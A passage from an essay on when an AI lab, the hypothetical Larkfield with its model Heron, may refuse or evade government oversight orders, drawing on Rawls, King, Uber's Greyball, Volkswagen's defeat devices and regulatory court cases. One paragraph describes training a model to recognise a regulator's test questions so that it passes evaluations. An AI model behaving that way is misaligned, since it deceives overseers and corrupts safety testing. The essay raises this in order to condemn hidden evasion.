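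Refusing to act also usually leaves more of the decision to public authorities than refusing to stop does. If Larkfield won't build a search tool for the police, they can hire another company or build it themselves, but hardly anyone else can take Heron offline if Larkfield refuses.

A lab also has more reason to distrust its objection to an order to stop than its objection to an order to act, because stopping costs it money. Obeying an order to act is often profitable, and in the Pentagon's case obeying came with a contract. But refusing an order to act can also serve a company's interests. A company may refuse to hand over data mainly to protect its brand, as prosecutors said of Apple.

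Many orders to act are harmless, however. An agency might tell Larkfield to keep its records, report accidents or train its staff, and the company would have no good reason to refuse just because these orders require it to do something. Some orders to act are also worded as orders to stop. Larkfield would have to retrain Heron to comply with "Stop refusing our requests", for example. The more basic question is how much harm obedience will do before anybody can correct a mistake, and the distinction between orders to act and orders to stop is a shortcut to answering it. That harm tends to be greater for orders to act, so the earlier threshold for disobedience is lower for them.

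### A stop order that leaves defenders exposed

Suppose 500 hospitals use Heron to find weaknesses in their computer systems, and an agency suspends it because attackers might use it too. Without Heron, each hospital's weekly chance of a serious breach is 0.1 percentage points higher, so we would expect 1.5 additional breaches over three weeks. Lifting the order wouldn't undo the theft of patients' records, so the suspension would permanently harm people who have no part in the dispute.

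Larkfield should still take Heron offline. The 0.1 figure is Larkfield's own estimate, and the hospitals are its customers. The agency may know of attackers who are already using Heron, in which case keeping it online could cause more breaches than it prevents. Larkfield can send the hospitals any flaws Heron has already found, if the order allows it. It should ask the agency the same day to exempt the hospitals and, if the agency refuses, ask a court for a stay limited to them. A limited exemption is better than restoring Heron for everyone because it leaves most of the agency's protection in place.

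An exemption may come too slowly. In June the first approved users waited two weeks to get Mythos 5 back, and a determined attacker could do a lot of damage in that time. A good stop order would exempt known defenders from the start, or at least give them a few days to find another tool. But if labs could ignore an order whenever they had important customers, no order would stop a popular model.

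The answer might change if Heron were defending a hospital against an attack when the order arrived. Cutting it off within five minutes could kill someone, and a sensible regulator would presumably want Larkfield to finish. Larkfield should call the agency and ask for a few more hours to do so, but it shouldn't use one hospital's emergency as a reason to keep Heron available to everyone else.

### An order to remove a safeguard

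A lab that refused to relax any safeguard would also make mistakes. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using an ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. According to Lin's order, Anthropic worked with the agency to make the model usable for the agency's mission. A model that won't discuss dangerous diseases with the people whose job is to control them is a poor product, and Anthropic was right to change it.

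Now suppose an agency orders Larkfield to remove the safeguard that keeps Heron from explaining how to make nerve agents. The agency wants the altered model for a dozen cleared scientists, who will use it on isolated computers to develop treatments. Obeying is an act, but a fairly reversible one, because the agency can delete the model when the project ends and few people will have seen its answers. Larkfield might reasonably ask for an outside check on the computers' security. If it got one, it would have little reason to refuse except distrust of the agency.

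The case would be very different if the agency wanted the altered model for every federal employee, or wanted Larkfield to give its weights to a dozen contractors. One leak could then give anyone the instructions. If the law allows it, Larkfield should refuse publicly, for instance by giving up the contract, and offer the version for the cleared scientists instead. If the order is binding, Larkfield should ask a court for a stay before the deadline. If no court grants one, Larkfield can no longer lawfully refuse.

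## Open disobedience and hidden evasion

A lab that breaks a binding order can do so openly or pretend to comply. Most arguments for breaking the law on principle concern people who marched without permits or refused to fight in wars. Those arguments don't automatically apply to a company with lobbyists and a flagship product.

### Rawls and King

Rawls gives the standard account of civil disobedience in *John Rawls on Civil Disobedience*, and it applies only to societies that are already nearly just. He defines civil disobedience as a public, nonviolent and conscientious breach of law, usually meant to change a law or policy. People who disobey in this way show "fidelity to law" by acting openly and accepting the legal consequences. Accepting the penalty also helps prove their sincerity. Rawls says it is hard to convince others that one's motives are conscientious, or even to be sure of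 it oneself.

Rawls sets three main conditions:

1. The injustice is serious and clear, such as denying a minority the vote.
2. Normal political appeals have failed. People needn't exhaust every legal means, and in extreme cases they may not have to try any first.
3. If many groups have an equally good case, and the constitution would suffer if they all disobeyed, they hold back or coordinate.

The first condition excludes most disputes about oversight orders. Rawls thought people should not normally use civil disobedience against economic policies, because judging such policies takes statistics, speculative theory and "plain hunch", and self-interest easily distorts the answer. Judging how dangerous Heron is presents the same problem. An order to identify peaceful demonstrators is different, since anyone can see which liberty it threatens.

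Martin Luther King Jr. defended breaking unjust laws in *Letter from Birmingham Jail* (1963), which he wrote while jailed for the city's Good Friday march. He held that a person who breaks an unjust law must do so "openly, lovingly, and with a willingness ...". He rejected "evading or defying the law", which he associated with segregationists. Before the Birmingham campaign began, its leaders had gathered facts, tried to negotiate, and asked volunteers whether they could endure jail.

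Rawls distinguishes civil disobedience from conscientious refusal, which is noncompliance with a direct legal command or "administrative order". Conscientious refusal describes a lab's situation better. Someone who refuses such an order doesn't have to be trying to persuade the majority, and often doesn't have to try legal routes first. A soldier, for example, doesn't have to carry out an evil command while waiting for an appeal.

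Many later philosophers find the conditions for civil disobedience too strict. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience*, Kimberley Brownlee and William Scheuerman think people may act secretly if they take responsibility afterwards, as Edward Snowden did. Howard Zinn thought people had no duty to accept punishment for an act that was right. Robin Celikates drops the requirement of fidelity to law, and Candice Delmas argues that even covert or evasive disobedience can be justified.

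These critics have a good case when the person disobeying has little power. A whistleblower may face decades in prison, and people who shelter migrants would expose those migrants by acting openly. But Larkfield can get a meeting with a senator, so it doesn't need secrecy to be heard. A Larkfield engineer who leaks a secret order might have a claim to the looser conditions, but the company has very little claim to them.

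### Can a company accept the penalty?

Accepting the penalty, as King was willing to do, means nothing if the penalty is a business expense. A company can't go to jail, and a fine may be small compared with its profits. Suppose Heron earns Larkfield $20 million a day in profit, and a court fines Larkfield $250,000 a day, doubling every week, as the government proposed for Yahoo. The daily fine doesn't exceed the daily profit until the eighth week. By the end of the seventh, Larkfield has paid about $222 million in fines and earned $980 million from Heron.

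The people who decide to disobey may also not be the ones who bear the consequences. If the government eventually shuts the company down, shareholders lose money, employees lose jobs, and users lose the service. King's volunteers had agreed to go to jail, but the members of a pension fund that owns Larkfield shares have not agreed to take part in its protest.

Profit creates a further problem, because Rawls says civil disobedience can't rest solely on self-interest. The people who disobey can still benefit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that King and Gandhi belonged to the groups whose rights they defended and had much to gain. But they stood to gain rights that other people already had, whereas a lab that keeps a banned model online gains customers from competitors that obeyed.

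Ripken (2024), in *Corporate Civil Disobedience*, argues that companies can break the law for reasons of conscience, and that their dissent can be useful in a democracy. A 2025 paper also titled *Corporate civil disobedience* objects that managers of large companies make such decisions for employees and shareholders who have little say, and that these companies already have too much political influence. It allows exceptions for small businesses, like the Atlanta hotels that defied segregation and were boycotted for it, and for resistance when democracy itself is under attack. The second exception is risky for a lab to rely on, because an executive who has just received an unwelcome order can easily come to see it as the start of a dictatorship.

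Directors can face personal consequences. In Delaware, where about half of publicly traded American companies are incorporated, directors breach their duties to the company if they knowingly have it break the law, even if this is profitable. *Havens for Corporate Lawbreaking* (2026) warns that Nevada and the Cayman Islands have made it much harder for shareholders to sue directors over this. But even in Delaware the right to sue belongs to shareholders, who may not object to profitable law-breaking.

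A lab could partly meet the condition by ensuring that it would lose more by disobeying than by obeying. Larkfield could give away everything it earns while it defies the order, and the executives responsible could sign the decision and accept prosecution. A company unwilling to do either is probably protecting its business.

### Has corporate law-breaking improved the law?

Some companies break laws that deserve to change. In *Corporate Disobedience*, the law professor Elizabeth Pollman (2018) collects examples, including brewers who defied nineteenth-century prohibition, a cereal maker that put banned health claims about fiber on its boxes, and marijuana businesses that operate despite federal law. Pollman thinks such conduct can do great harm but has also helped modernize the law.

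*Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (Barry and Pollman, 2016) studies companies for which changing the law is part of the business plan. Some enter a market illegally or in a legal gray area, grow "too big to ban", and then mobilize their users. When New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, proposed limits on Uber in 2015, the company offered free rides to a protest at City Hall. It also added an app feature that purported to show how his plan would affect users and always predicted a 25-minute wait. City Hall received more than 20,000 emails in five days and dropped the plan.

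The argument for this strategy is that old rules often protect established businesses, which lobby to keep them. Customers don't campaign for a service they have never tried. By breaking the rule, a company shows them what they are missing, and legislators find out what voters want. *Lawbreaking as Lawmaking* (2024) says such lawbreaking offers opportunities for "democratic feedback and dynamism". Portland, Oregon, is a reasonable example. Uber launched there illegally in December 2014, and within a year the city had adopted permanent rules that let such companies operate.

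But user feedback is much less informative about AI safety. People who take a ride can judge whether it was quick and cheap. Heron's users can tell whether it writes good code, but not whether it would help somebody make a nerve agent, and the likely victims may never have used Heron. Twenty thousand emails defending Heron would mostly show that it is popular. A city can also tighten its taxi rules after a bad year, but a lab that released a dangerous model's weights to change the law could never take them back.

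Oversight orders are also rarely outdated the way taxi rules can be, and a lab can answer them with evidence. A lab that grows too big to ban defeats the purpose of a power to block dangerous models, because officials would have to use that power before millions of people depend on the model.

The successes are also a biased sample, because companies whose illegal products hurt people seldom appear in histories of innovation. In 2015 the writer Charles Murray urged companies to break rules they consider "pointless, stupid or tyrannical". The Center for Progressive Reform's *Corporate Crime Is Not ‘Civil Disobedience’* called this a profound misunderstanding of civil disobedience. Murray's test lets a company decide whether a rule is pointless, even though the company would save money by deciding that it is.

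Pollman suggests asking, among other things, whether a company broke the law openly or secretly. Uber did both in Portland. The city knew about the illegal launch and could respond with a lawsuit and then with new rules, but Uber was also hiding rides from the city's inspectors.

### Uber's Greyball

Inspectors in Portland enforced the rules by ordering rides. Uber used its Greyball software, which its general counsel had approved, to identify their accounts and keep drivers away. On December 5, 2014, one official booked four Uber rides outside a concert hall in half an hour, and all four drivers canceled. The Portland Bureau of Transportation's *Greyball Audit Report* (2017) found that Uber had tagged 17 accounts, at least 16 of which belonged to officials, and had blocked 29 ride requests in two weeks.

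After Portland sued, Uber stopped operating in the city on December 21. It removed the tags when it received a permit the following April. The city didn't learn how the tool worked until the New York Times exposed it in March 2017. Uber had also used it in other cities, including Boston, Paris and Las Vegas. Fortune (2017) reported that Uber said it had created the program to prevent fraud and protect drivers, and that federal prosecutors had opened a criminal investigation. The Drive's *Uber Used ‘Greyball’ Software to Evade 16 Government Officials, Portland Probe Finds* noted that Portland imposed no fine but planned stricter enforcement.

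### Volkswagen's test software

Uber kept inspectors from seeing its service, while Volkswagen gave regulators false emissions results. Starting with the 2009 model year, its diesel cars in the United States carried software that detected emissions tests from clues such as speed and steering wheel position. The software turned the pollution controls fully on only during a test, and on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

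Researchers at West Virginia University reported unexpectedly high emissions in road tests in 2014. For more than a year Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a supposed repair. It admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators made clear that they wouldn't approve its next diesel models. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. In 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three felonies in the United States and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties. American judges sent two of its employees to prison.

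An AI lab could do much the same. Larkfield could train Heron to recognize the agency's test questions and refuse only those. The agency would wrongly conclude that Heron was safe, and each extra test of the same kind would make it more confident.

### Lavabit's tiny print

Ladar Levison ran Lavabit, a small encrypted email company in Texas with about 400,000 users. In June 2013 a court ordered him to help the FBI record whom one user, Edward Snowden, was emailing and when. The FBI later demanded Lavabit's encryption keys, which could have exposed every user's traffic. Levison offered to collect the information on Snowden himself, but prosecutors wanted it in real time.

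On August 1 a judge ordered Levison to hand over the keys by the next day. He delivered them on 11 pages of paper in 4-point type. An agent would have had to copy 2,560 barely legible characters, and one mistake would have made the keys useless. The judge fined him $5,000 a day until he supplied a usable electronic copy, which he did two days later. On August 8 he closed the company, saying publicly that he would not become complicit in crimes against the American people.

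Levison had a much better cause than Uber or Volkswagen. He was protecting people who weren't suspected of anything, and he gave up his business to do it. His printout fooled nobody for long, but it also gained him only a few days and gave the judge a reason to distrust him. In 2014 an appeals court upheld the contempt finding without deciding whether the government could demand the keys, because Levison hadn't properly raised his main objections before the trial judge. If he had refused openly and stated those objections clearly, the court might have issued a ruling that helped other companies.

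Bad-faith compliance is deliberate, unlike ritualism, which can develop unintentionally. It can also stay within the letter of the law. *Uncivil Obedience* examines people who protest by following rules too literally, and argues that this poses as serious a dilemma for public law as civil disobedience does. If an agency asks Larkfield for "all records" about Heron, Larkfield could send 40 million unsorted pages. That would be a fair protest if Larkfield told the agency the request was too broad and offered an index. Without the index, it would be a way to hide the one relevant page.

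### Why hiding does more harm than refusing

Hidden evasion keeps an agency from responding, and it can also lead the agency to false conclusions. Suppose an agency suspends Heron to stop a series of attacks on hospitals, and Larkfield secretly keeps serving Heron under another name. If the attacks continue, officials may conclude that Heron had nothing to do with them. If the attacks stop for some other reason, officials may credit the suspension and use the same remedy next time.

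Hidden evasion also harms honest labs. Suppose that one model in ten is dangerous, that an agency's test catches 90% of dangerous models, and that safe models always pass. A model that passes then has about a 1.1% chance of being dangerous. Now suppose that a fifth of labs, whether or not their models are dangerous, rig the test so that they always pass. The agency can't tell which labs these are, so it has to assume that an honest lab's passing model has about a 3.0% chance of being dangerous, nearly three times as high as before.

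Portland's response to Greyball followed this pattern. The city also investigated Uber's rival Lyft, which nobody had accused of anything. Officials compared inspections ordered through the apps with surprise inspections at the airport, where software couldn't warn drivers. They found no sign that either company had evaded them since April 2015, but added that it is "inherently difficult to prove a negative". The Portland Bureau of Transportation wrote that Uber had "cast a cloud" over the whole industry, and recommended more inspectors, real-time data, and harsher penalties for any company that deceived officials. Of 17 other agencies that answered its survey, seven had suspected companies of using such software, but only four said they had evidence.

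Volkswagen's rivals also came under closer scrutiny. A week after formally accusing Volkswagen, the Environmental Protection Agency told all carmakers that it would start testing for hidden software under ordinary driving conditions. This improved oversight, but it happened because outsiders had uncovered the fraud. If Volkswagen had openly said it couldn't meet the standard, regulators might have started working on better tests years earlier. Similar evasion by an AI lab might go undiscovered, because few outsiders can measure what a lab does with a model it uses only internally.

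Evading an order is worse than openly refusing it, even when the order is wrong. If the agency later discovers the deception, it has little reason to believe the lab's evidence that the order was a mistake. For example, Larkfield's logs were its best defense against the mislabeled nerve-agent transcripts, but the agency would be unlikely to trust logs from a company that had faked a test.

### The narrow case for open disobedience

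At 6 p.m. on a Friday, an official orders Larkfield to remove its model's safeguard against giving nerve-agent instructions and send the altered model's weights to 12 contractors by midnight. That morning, the government's own security agency had warned that hackers were inside four of the contractors' networks. The official refuses Larkfield's request for a delay. Larkfield files for an emergency stay, but no judge can consider it before 9 a.m.

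Larkfield should refuse to send the weights. The conditions below come from Rawls, King, and the features that make a company's disobedience especially hard to justify.

| Condition | How Larkfield meets it | A change that would make it fail |
|---|---|---|
| Obeying would cause grave and irreversible harm | Hackers could copy the weights, and nobody could recall them | The order only takes Heron offline for the weekend |
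| People with no stake in the company can see the danger | The government's own warning names the contractors | The only evidence is Larkfield's private analysis |
| No court can act in time | Larkfield applied at once, and the judge is unavailable until morning | Larkfield had the order for two weeks and waited |
| The company refuses no more than it must | It offers the cleared scientists supervised access on isolated computers | It also stops reporting accidents to the agency |
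| It acts openly | It tells the agency before midnight that it won't comply | It sends damaged files and blames the network |
| It accepts the consequences | Named executives take responsibility, and the company gives up any gain | It moves the executives abroad |

The third condition limits how long the disobedience can last. Larkfield needs only nine hours, after which a judge can decide. If the judge hears the evidence and refuses a stay, the case for disobedience becomes far weaker, because somebody with no stake in Heron has now considered the danger. An engineer who still thinks the transfer is monstrous can resign rather than carry it out. But if the judge refuses the stay on a technicality, without considering the hackers, Larkfield should appeal immediately. If the transfer is due before the appeal court can act, Larkfield faces the same choice it faced on Friday night.

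Openness is harder when the order is secret. Announcing the order could be a separate crime and might show the hackers where to look. Larkfield can still be open with the agency, the court, and any members of Congress the law allows it to tell. That is less public than King's standard requires, but the authority would know that the company hasn't obeyed, which is the essential point.

Rawls's concern about everybody disobeying at once also matters less here, because if five labs wrongly refuse to send weights overnight, the government loses only a night's work. But if the labs each feel free to ignore orders to stop, one bad judgment could cause a disaster, so an order to stop will almost never meet the conditions. An exception might be an order forbidding Larkfield to warn hospitals about a flaw that attackers were using that night to shut down ventilators. Larkfield should then warn the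 hospitals, tell the agency it has done so, and obey the rest of the order.

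## What firms' challenges did to the regulators they fought

An agency that loses in court may gather better evidence and issue the same order again, or it may stop using the power altogether. It can take ten years to find out which. A lab that wants effective oversight should care about this outcome nearly as much as about winning, unlike a company that only wants its product back on the market.

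The well-known disputes are a biased sample, because textbooks seldom mention an agency that lost a case, corrected its mistake and reissued the order six months later. Presidents and judges also changed while these disputes went on, so a regulator that grew weaker after a lawsuit may have done so for some other reason. Pollsters rarely ask what people think of a chemicals office or a council of financial regulators, so the effect on public trust is mostly guesswork.

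### Benzene and significant risk

Benzene, a common industrial solvent, causes leukemia. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the limit on workers' average exposure from 10 parts per million to 1. OSHA had good evidence of leukemia at much higher exposures, but very little at exposures near 10 parts per million. It argued that nobody had found a safe level for a cancer-causing chemical, so the law required the lowest level that companies could feasibly reach.

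The American Petroleum Institute and other industry groups sued and won first in the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court. According to the text on FindLaw, the court held that OSHA did not have "unbridled discretion" to make workplaces free of all risk regardless of cost.

In *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), five of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices also rejected the limit, but for different reasons. Four held that before OSHA regulates a chemical, it must find that current exposure poses a significant risk and that a lower limit would reduce it. They said a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water is clearly not significant, but a reasonable person might think a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from gasoline vapor is. The fifth, William Rehnquist, thought Congress had unconstitutionally left the basic choice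 to the agency.

A law journal comment, *The Significant Risk Test and OSHA's Attempts to Regulate Toxic Substances*, called the opinion "lengthy and confusing" and the result a major setback for OSHA. On benzene itself, the setback was temporary. OSHA had been right about the danger, though its 1978 rule was unlawful. It did the calculation it had earlier said it couldn't do, and in 1987 it issued the same limit of 1 part per million, which is still in force. It estimated that leukemia would kill about 95 of every 1,000 workers exposed to 10 parts per million over a working lifetime, compared with about 10 at the new limit.

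The delay harmed workers. The public health researchers William Nicholson and Philip Landrigan later estimated that workers' exposures above the new limit between 1978 and 1987 would eventually cause between 30 and 490 deaths from leukemia. The range is wide, but even 30 deaths is a lot to accept for a better calculation.

The ruling also applied to every other chemical. In 1989 OSHA tried to catch up by updating the limits for 428 substances at once. Three years later another appeals court threw out all the new limits because OSHA hadn't shown a significant risk for each substance. Most of OSHA's exposure limits still date from the early 1970s. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2012 that OSHA had taken more than seven years on average to issue a major safety or health standard. It blamed demanding judicial review, OSHA's shifting priorities,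 and the procedures that Congress and presidents had added.

The test sometimes stopped a rule that OSHA couldn't support. In 1985 the Labor Secretary applied it to dust in cottonseed oil mills. According to the Justice Department, the medical experts agreed that the dust had some biological effect and unanimously recommended medical checks for the workers, partly to collect better evidence. The Secretary found too little evidence of a significant risk that lower limits would substantially reduce. One can see this as the test working properly, since OSHA didn't impose costs based on a guess. But the workers kept breathing the dust, so they bore the risk that it was harmful.

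The political scientist John Mendeloff put more of the blame on OSHA's own strictness. Each limit was so low and so expensive for industry that OSHA had to spend years defending it, and the agency might have saved more lives by setting looser limits on more chemicals. That seems at least partly right, and it makes the benzene ruling look less decisive than in most accounts.

On balance, OSHA became better at estimating risk but much slower to reduce it. A requirement to show significant risk could also improve AI oversight, provided the agency can get the evidence. OSHA could study workers whom benzene had already harmed, but an agency judging Larkfield's next model has no such record of harm and may depend on Larkfield for most of what it knows.

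### The asbestos ban

On July 12, 1989, after about ten years of work, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned most products containing asbestos, which causes lung cancer and other fatal diseases. It used the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 and estimated that the ban would save 148 to 202 lives at a cost of $450 million to $800 million. Manufacturers sued, and in the Fifth Circuit's *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991) the judges struck down most of the ban. They found several faults:

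- The act told the EPA to choose the least burdensome measure that would give adequate protection. The EPA had compared a total ban with doing nothing, and had not properly assessed anything in between.
- It changed how it estimated people's exposure after the hearings had ended, so the companies had no chance to respond.
- It paid too little attention to the dangers of substitutes, such as brakes that might work less well without asbestos.
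- For some products the cost was enormous. By the EPA's own figures, banning asbestos pipe would cost $43 million to $76 million for each life it saved.

These complaints were about one rule, its evidence and its procedure, and nobody denied that the EPA could ban a dangerous chemical. But the court's reading of "least burdensome" applied to every future ban, so the EPA would have to work out the costs and benefits of each milder option before it could choose a stricter one. After 1991, the agency never again tried to ban a chemical under that version of the law, which people came to regard as a dead letter (Rothschild, 2024).

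Nakayama (1992) defended the ruling as an example of how judges can prevent wasteful regulation. Nakayama argued that toxic substances are neither completely safe nor completely unsafe, so an agency has to weigh what people lose by giving one up. This is a good argument for asbestos pipe, because $43 million could save far more than one life if spent on road safety. What followed is much harder to defend, because the EPA also stopped trying to ban chemicals for which a ban might have cost far less per life saved.

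OSHA recovered from its loss in court and the EPA didn't, partly because OSHA lacked only one finding, which it could make once it agreed to do the calculation. The EPA had spent a decade on asbestos, which everybody knew was deadly, and had still lost, so its staff had little reason to expect success with a chemical whose dangers were less certain. But the EPA also chose not to try a narrower ban with better analysis, and nobody can say how the Fifth Circuit would have ruled on one.

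The small part of the ban that survived covers flooring felt, rollboard, three kinds of asbestos paper and any new use of asbestos, according to EPA's *Asbestos Ban and Phase Out*. Most other uses disappeared anyway. American consumption fell from about 800,000 metric tons in 1973 to under 1,000 a year by the late 2010s, largely because sick workers sued manufacturers. So the ruling probably did more harm to people exposed to other chemicals than to people exposed to asbestos.

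Congress rewrote the law in 2016. It dropped the "least burdensome" requirement and told the EPA to ignore cost when deciding whether a chemical poses an unreasonable risk, and to consider it only when choosing a remedy. In March 2024 the EPA used the new law to ban chrysotile, the only kind of asbestos that companies still imported, though it gave some factories up to 12 years to stop using it.

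That ban went to the Fifth Circuit too. *EPA defends Biden-era asbestos ban in court* (Borst, 2026) describes the June 1 hearing, where industry lawyers argued that the EPA had gone too far, while unions and public health groups said it hadn't gone far enough. The judges seemed ready to side with the EPA. They showed little interest in either argument and asked only whether the challengers had the right to sue.

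The EPA now has a stronger power than the one it lost, but getting it took 25 years and an act of Congress. A similar delay in AI regulation would span many generations of models, since a typical frontier model is obsolete within about a year.

### MetLife and GE Capital

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of senior financial regulators. The council can designate a company that isn't a bank for Federal Reserve supervision and stricter standards if the company's collapse could threaten the country's financial stability. It designated four such companies: the insurers AIG, Prudential and MetLife, and General Electric's lending arm, GE Capital.

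Business Insurance (2016) reported that MetLife was the only one of the three insurers to sue. Judge Rosemary Collyer rescinded its designation on March 30, 2016. Insurance Journal's *Judge Calls FSOC Review of MetLife ‘Fatally Flawed;’ Government Vows Appeal* (2016) explains that the council had assumed MetLife was in financial distress and asked what would happen next, although its own guidelines required it to analyze how vulnerable MetLife was to such distress. Collyer also found that the council had never estimated the losses MetLife's collapse would cause to others and had refused to consider what designation would cost the company. Dechert's *MetLife Opinion Turns the Tables on FSOC* summarizes her view that the council couldn't know whether designation did more harm than good without knowing those costs.

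The council reasonably answered that a regulator that waits for signs of distress may wait too long, since few people would have called AIG likely to fail before 2008. An AI agency might make a similar argument about a model that has never helped anyone build a weapon. But the council had promised in its guidelines to consider vulnerability, and it should have either done so or changed the guidelines first.

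Treasury Secretary Jack Lew strongly disagreed with the ruling (Lambert, 2016, *MetLife's 'too big to fail' tag is 'arbitrary, capricious'*), and the government appealed. The Trump administration then settled the case in January 2018, which left Collyer's ruling in place, according to the encyclopedia entry *MetLife Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council*. The council had released AIG a few months earlier and released Prudential later that year, by which time it had no designated companies left outside banking.

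In 2019 the council adopted much of what Collyer had required. Under new guidance, it had to estimate the costs and benefits of a designation and the likelihood that the company would get into distress. The council dropped those requirements in 2023, under President Biden, but still designated no companies. After MetLife in December 2014, it didn't designate another nonbank financial company in the following decade.

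The lawsuit alone can't explain this. Trump's officials disliked the power to designate companies and would probably have released the insurers anyway. But Biden's officials had four years to use it and rewrote the guidance without designating a company, presumably because they were worried about something, perhaps another lawsuit like MetLife's. The power still exists in law, and the next crisis may show whether the council can use it.

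GE Capital shrank its business instead of suing. The council designated it in 2013, and in 2015 General Electric announced it would sell most of the business. By spring 2016, GE Capital had cut its assets by more than half, relied much less on short-term borrowing, and no longer lent to American consumers. The day after Collyer ruled for MetLife, GE Capital asked the council to lift its designation, and the council agreed in June.

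This is close to an ideal result for a regulator. The company became less dangerous, the council gained practice in ending a designation, and no court narrowed its power. But General Electric also had commercial reasons to sell, because many investors wanted it to be a manufacturer rather than a lender. And while MetLife's case was still undecided, the company announced that it would separate a large part of its American business, citing regulation as one reason. The lesson may be that companies have a reason to reduce their risk when doing so can end their designation.

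An AI lab can't always copy GE Capital, because it can't sell part of a model. Larkfield could limit Heron to customers it has vetted, or retrain it to remove knowledge about nerve agents. Either would help only if the agency said in advance how much risk reduction would be enough. GE Capital knew the council would look at the changes it had made, because Congress had required the council to review each designation every year.

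### 23andMe's return

In November 2013 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent a warning letter to 23andMe, which sold $99 genetic tests by mail. The company told customers about their risk of various diseases and how they might respond to certain drugs. A warning letter isn't a binding order, but if a company ignores one, a court could stop its sales.

The FDA feared that a false alarm about breast cancer could lead a woman to have unnecessary surgery, or that customers might change the dose of a blood thinner on their own. Its procedure was very different from a 90-minute deadline. The agency listed more than 14 meetings and calls with 23andMe and complained that the company hadn't been in touch since May. 23andMe's chief executive, Anne Wojcicki, admitted that the company was behind on its responses.

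The letter was open to dispute. The geneticist Robert Green and the legal scholar Nita Farahany argued in *Nature* that the FDA was being overcautious, because studies had found that people who learned their genetic risks seldom did anything drastic. 23andMe could have made that argument in court, and might also have questioned whether the FDA had any power over tests that a laboratory designs and runs itself. In March 2025 a federal judge in Texas rejected an FDA rule that claimed broad power over such tests.

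In December 2013, 23andMe stopped giving health reports to new customers. It kept selling ancestry results and began running the studies the FDA wanted, including tests of whether ordinary people understood the reports. In February 2015 the FDA authorized a test that tells prospective parents whether they carry a gene for Bloom syndrome, a rare inherited disease. In 2017 it authorized reports on the risk of ten conditions, including Parkinson's and late-onset Alzheimer's disease, and in 2018 it authorized a limited report on breast cancer genes.

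The FDA also gained a working method, which it had lacked in 2013, for judging tests that people buy without a doctor. It published the conditions a company had to meet and exempted many similar tests from full review. The conditions were important for the breast cancer report, which covers only three of the thousands of known harmful variants in the BRCA genes, so 23andMe has to make clear that a negative result doesn't rule out a high risk. The FDA probably also gained some public trust by stopping a product that worried it and later approving a better-tested one.

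Customers lost access to 23andMe's health reports for almost two years, and some would have benefited from them. Small competitors also faced a costly review that 23andMe could afford, so cooperation gave the company an advantage over them. The advantage didn't last, and 23andMe filed for bankruptcy in March 2025 after a large data breach and years of weak sales. Sales were weak mostly because customers need only one genetic test. A lab that helps an agency write its first safety tests could gain a similar advantage, and officials should be wary if the tests suit the lab's products especially well.

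Of these disputes, 23andMe's is the most encouraging for a lab that obeys a decision it dislikes, but the outcome depended on the agency's willingness to say what it wanted. A lab in Anthropic's position on the afternoon of June 12 could not have designed a study to satisfy officials who had not shown it their evidence.

### SpaceX and the labor board

In January 2024 officials at the National Labor Relations Board accused SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, of illegally firing eight employees who had circulated a letter criticizing him. SpaceX sued the next day, arguing that the board was unconstitutional because the law made it too hard for the president to remove its members and the judges who hear its cases. SpaceX later brought a second suit in Texas over separate charges, and that suit reached the Fifth Circuit along with similar cases from two other companies.

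On August 19, the Fifth Circuit sided with the three companies in *Space Exploration v. NLRB* (2025). The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) explains that the court found the limits on removing board members probably invalid because the members wield executive power, which the Constitution gives to the president. The court left in place injunctions that stopped the board's proceedings against the companies.

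The ruling didn't depend on whether the companies had broken labor law, so even a company that had plainly fired someone illegally could have won on the same argument. One judge dissented in part. Littler's *Fifth Circuit Upholds Injunction Because NLRB Structure Likely Unconstitutional* describes the dissent's point that other appeals courts require a company to show that the limits on removal harm it, for example by showing that the president wanted to fire an official but held off because of them. The dissent seems right about this, since it is hard to see how SpaceX was worse off because the president couldn't easily fire the people judging it.

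Where a company sues also matters. The first benzene ruling, both asbestos cases and the SpaceX case went through the Fifth Circuit. Several trial courts elsewhere rejected the argument about the labor board that succeeded there. A lab could therefore get a broad ruling against its regulator partly by choosing where to sue.

The Supreme Court has since accepted most of SpaceX's argument, in a case the company had no part in. On June 29, 2026, it held 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may fire members of the Federal Trade Commission without giving a reason. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* notes that the decision overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had supported independent agencies. Proskauer's *What the Supreme Court's Slaughter Decision Means for the NLRB* says the reasoning strongly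 suggests that labor board members will lose their protection from removal too.

SpaceX's lawsuit blocked the charges against the company, but the Trump administration did more damage to the National Labor Relations Board. President Trump fired one of the board's members in January 2025, and for most of that year it had too few members to decide cases. His Justice Department also stopped defending the legal limits on removing board members.

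The argument also doesn't abolish an agency, because a court that finds limits on removal invalid usually strikes out only those limits. The board can then carry on, but its members know that the president can fire them for a decision he dislikes. A company worried about officials punishing their critics would gain very little from that. Anthropic, which wants protection against "political favoritism", has good reason not to make this argument even if it would win.

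All three of the serious AI bills in Congress put the new regulator in the Commerce Department, where the president can already fire the Secretary at will. The SpaceX argument would therefore do little harm to them. But *Slaughter* makes it harder for Congress to instead create a commission whose members the president can't easily remove, so courts would have to provide more of the protection against biased orders.

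### xAI's suits against three states

Elon Musk's AI company xAI, now called SpaceXAI, has sued California, Colorado and Minnesota. It is challenging general laws rather than orders addressed to it, but the suits are the nearest thing so far to a test of how AI companies' lawsuits affect AI oversight.

California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish a fairly general summary of the data they used to train their models. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, explains that an illustrator might learn which datasets a company used and when it collected them, but the law doesn't expressly require a searchable list of individual works.

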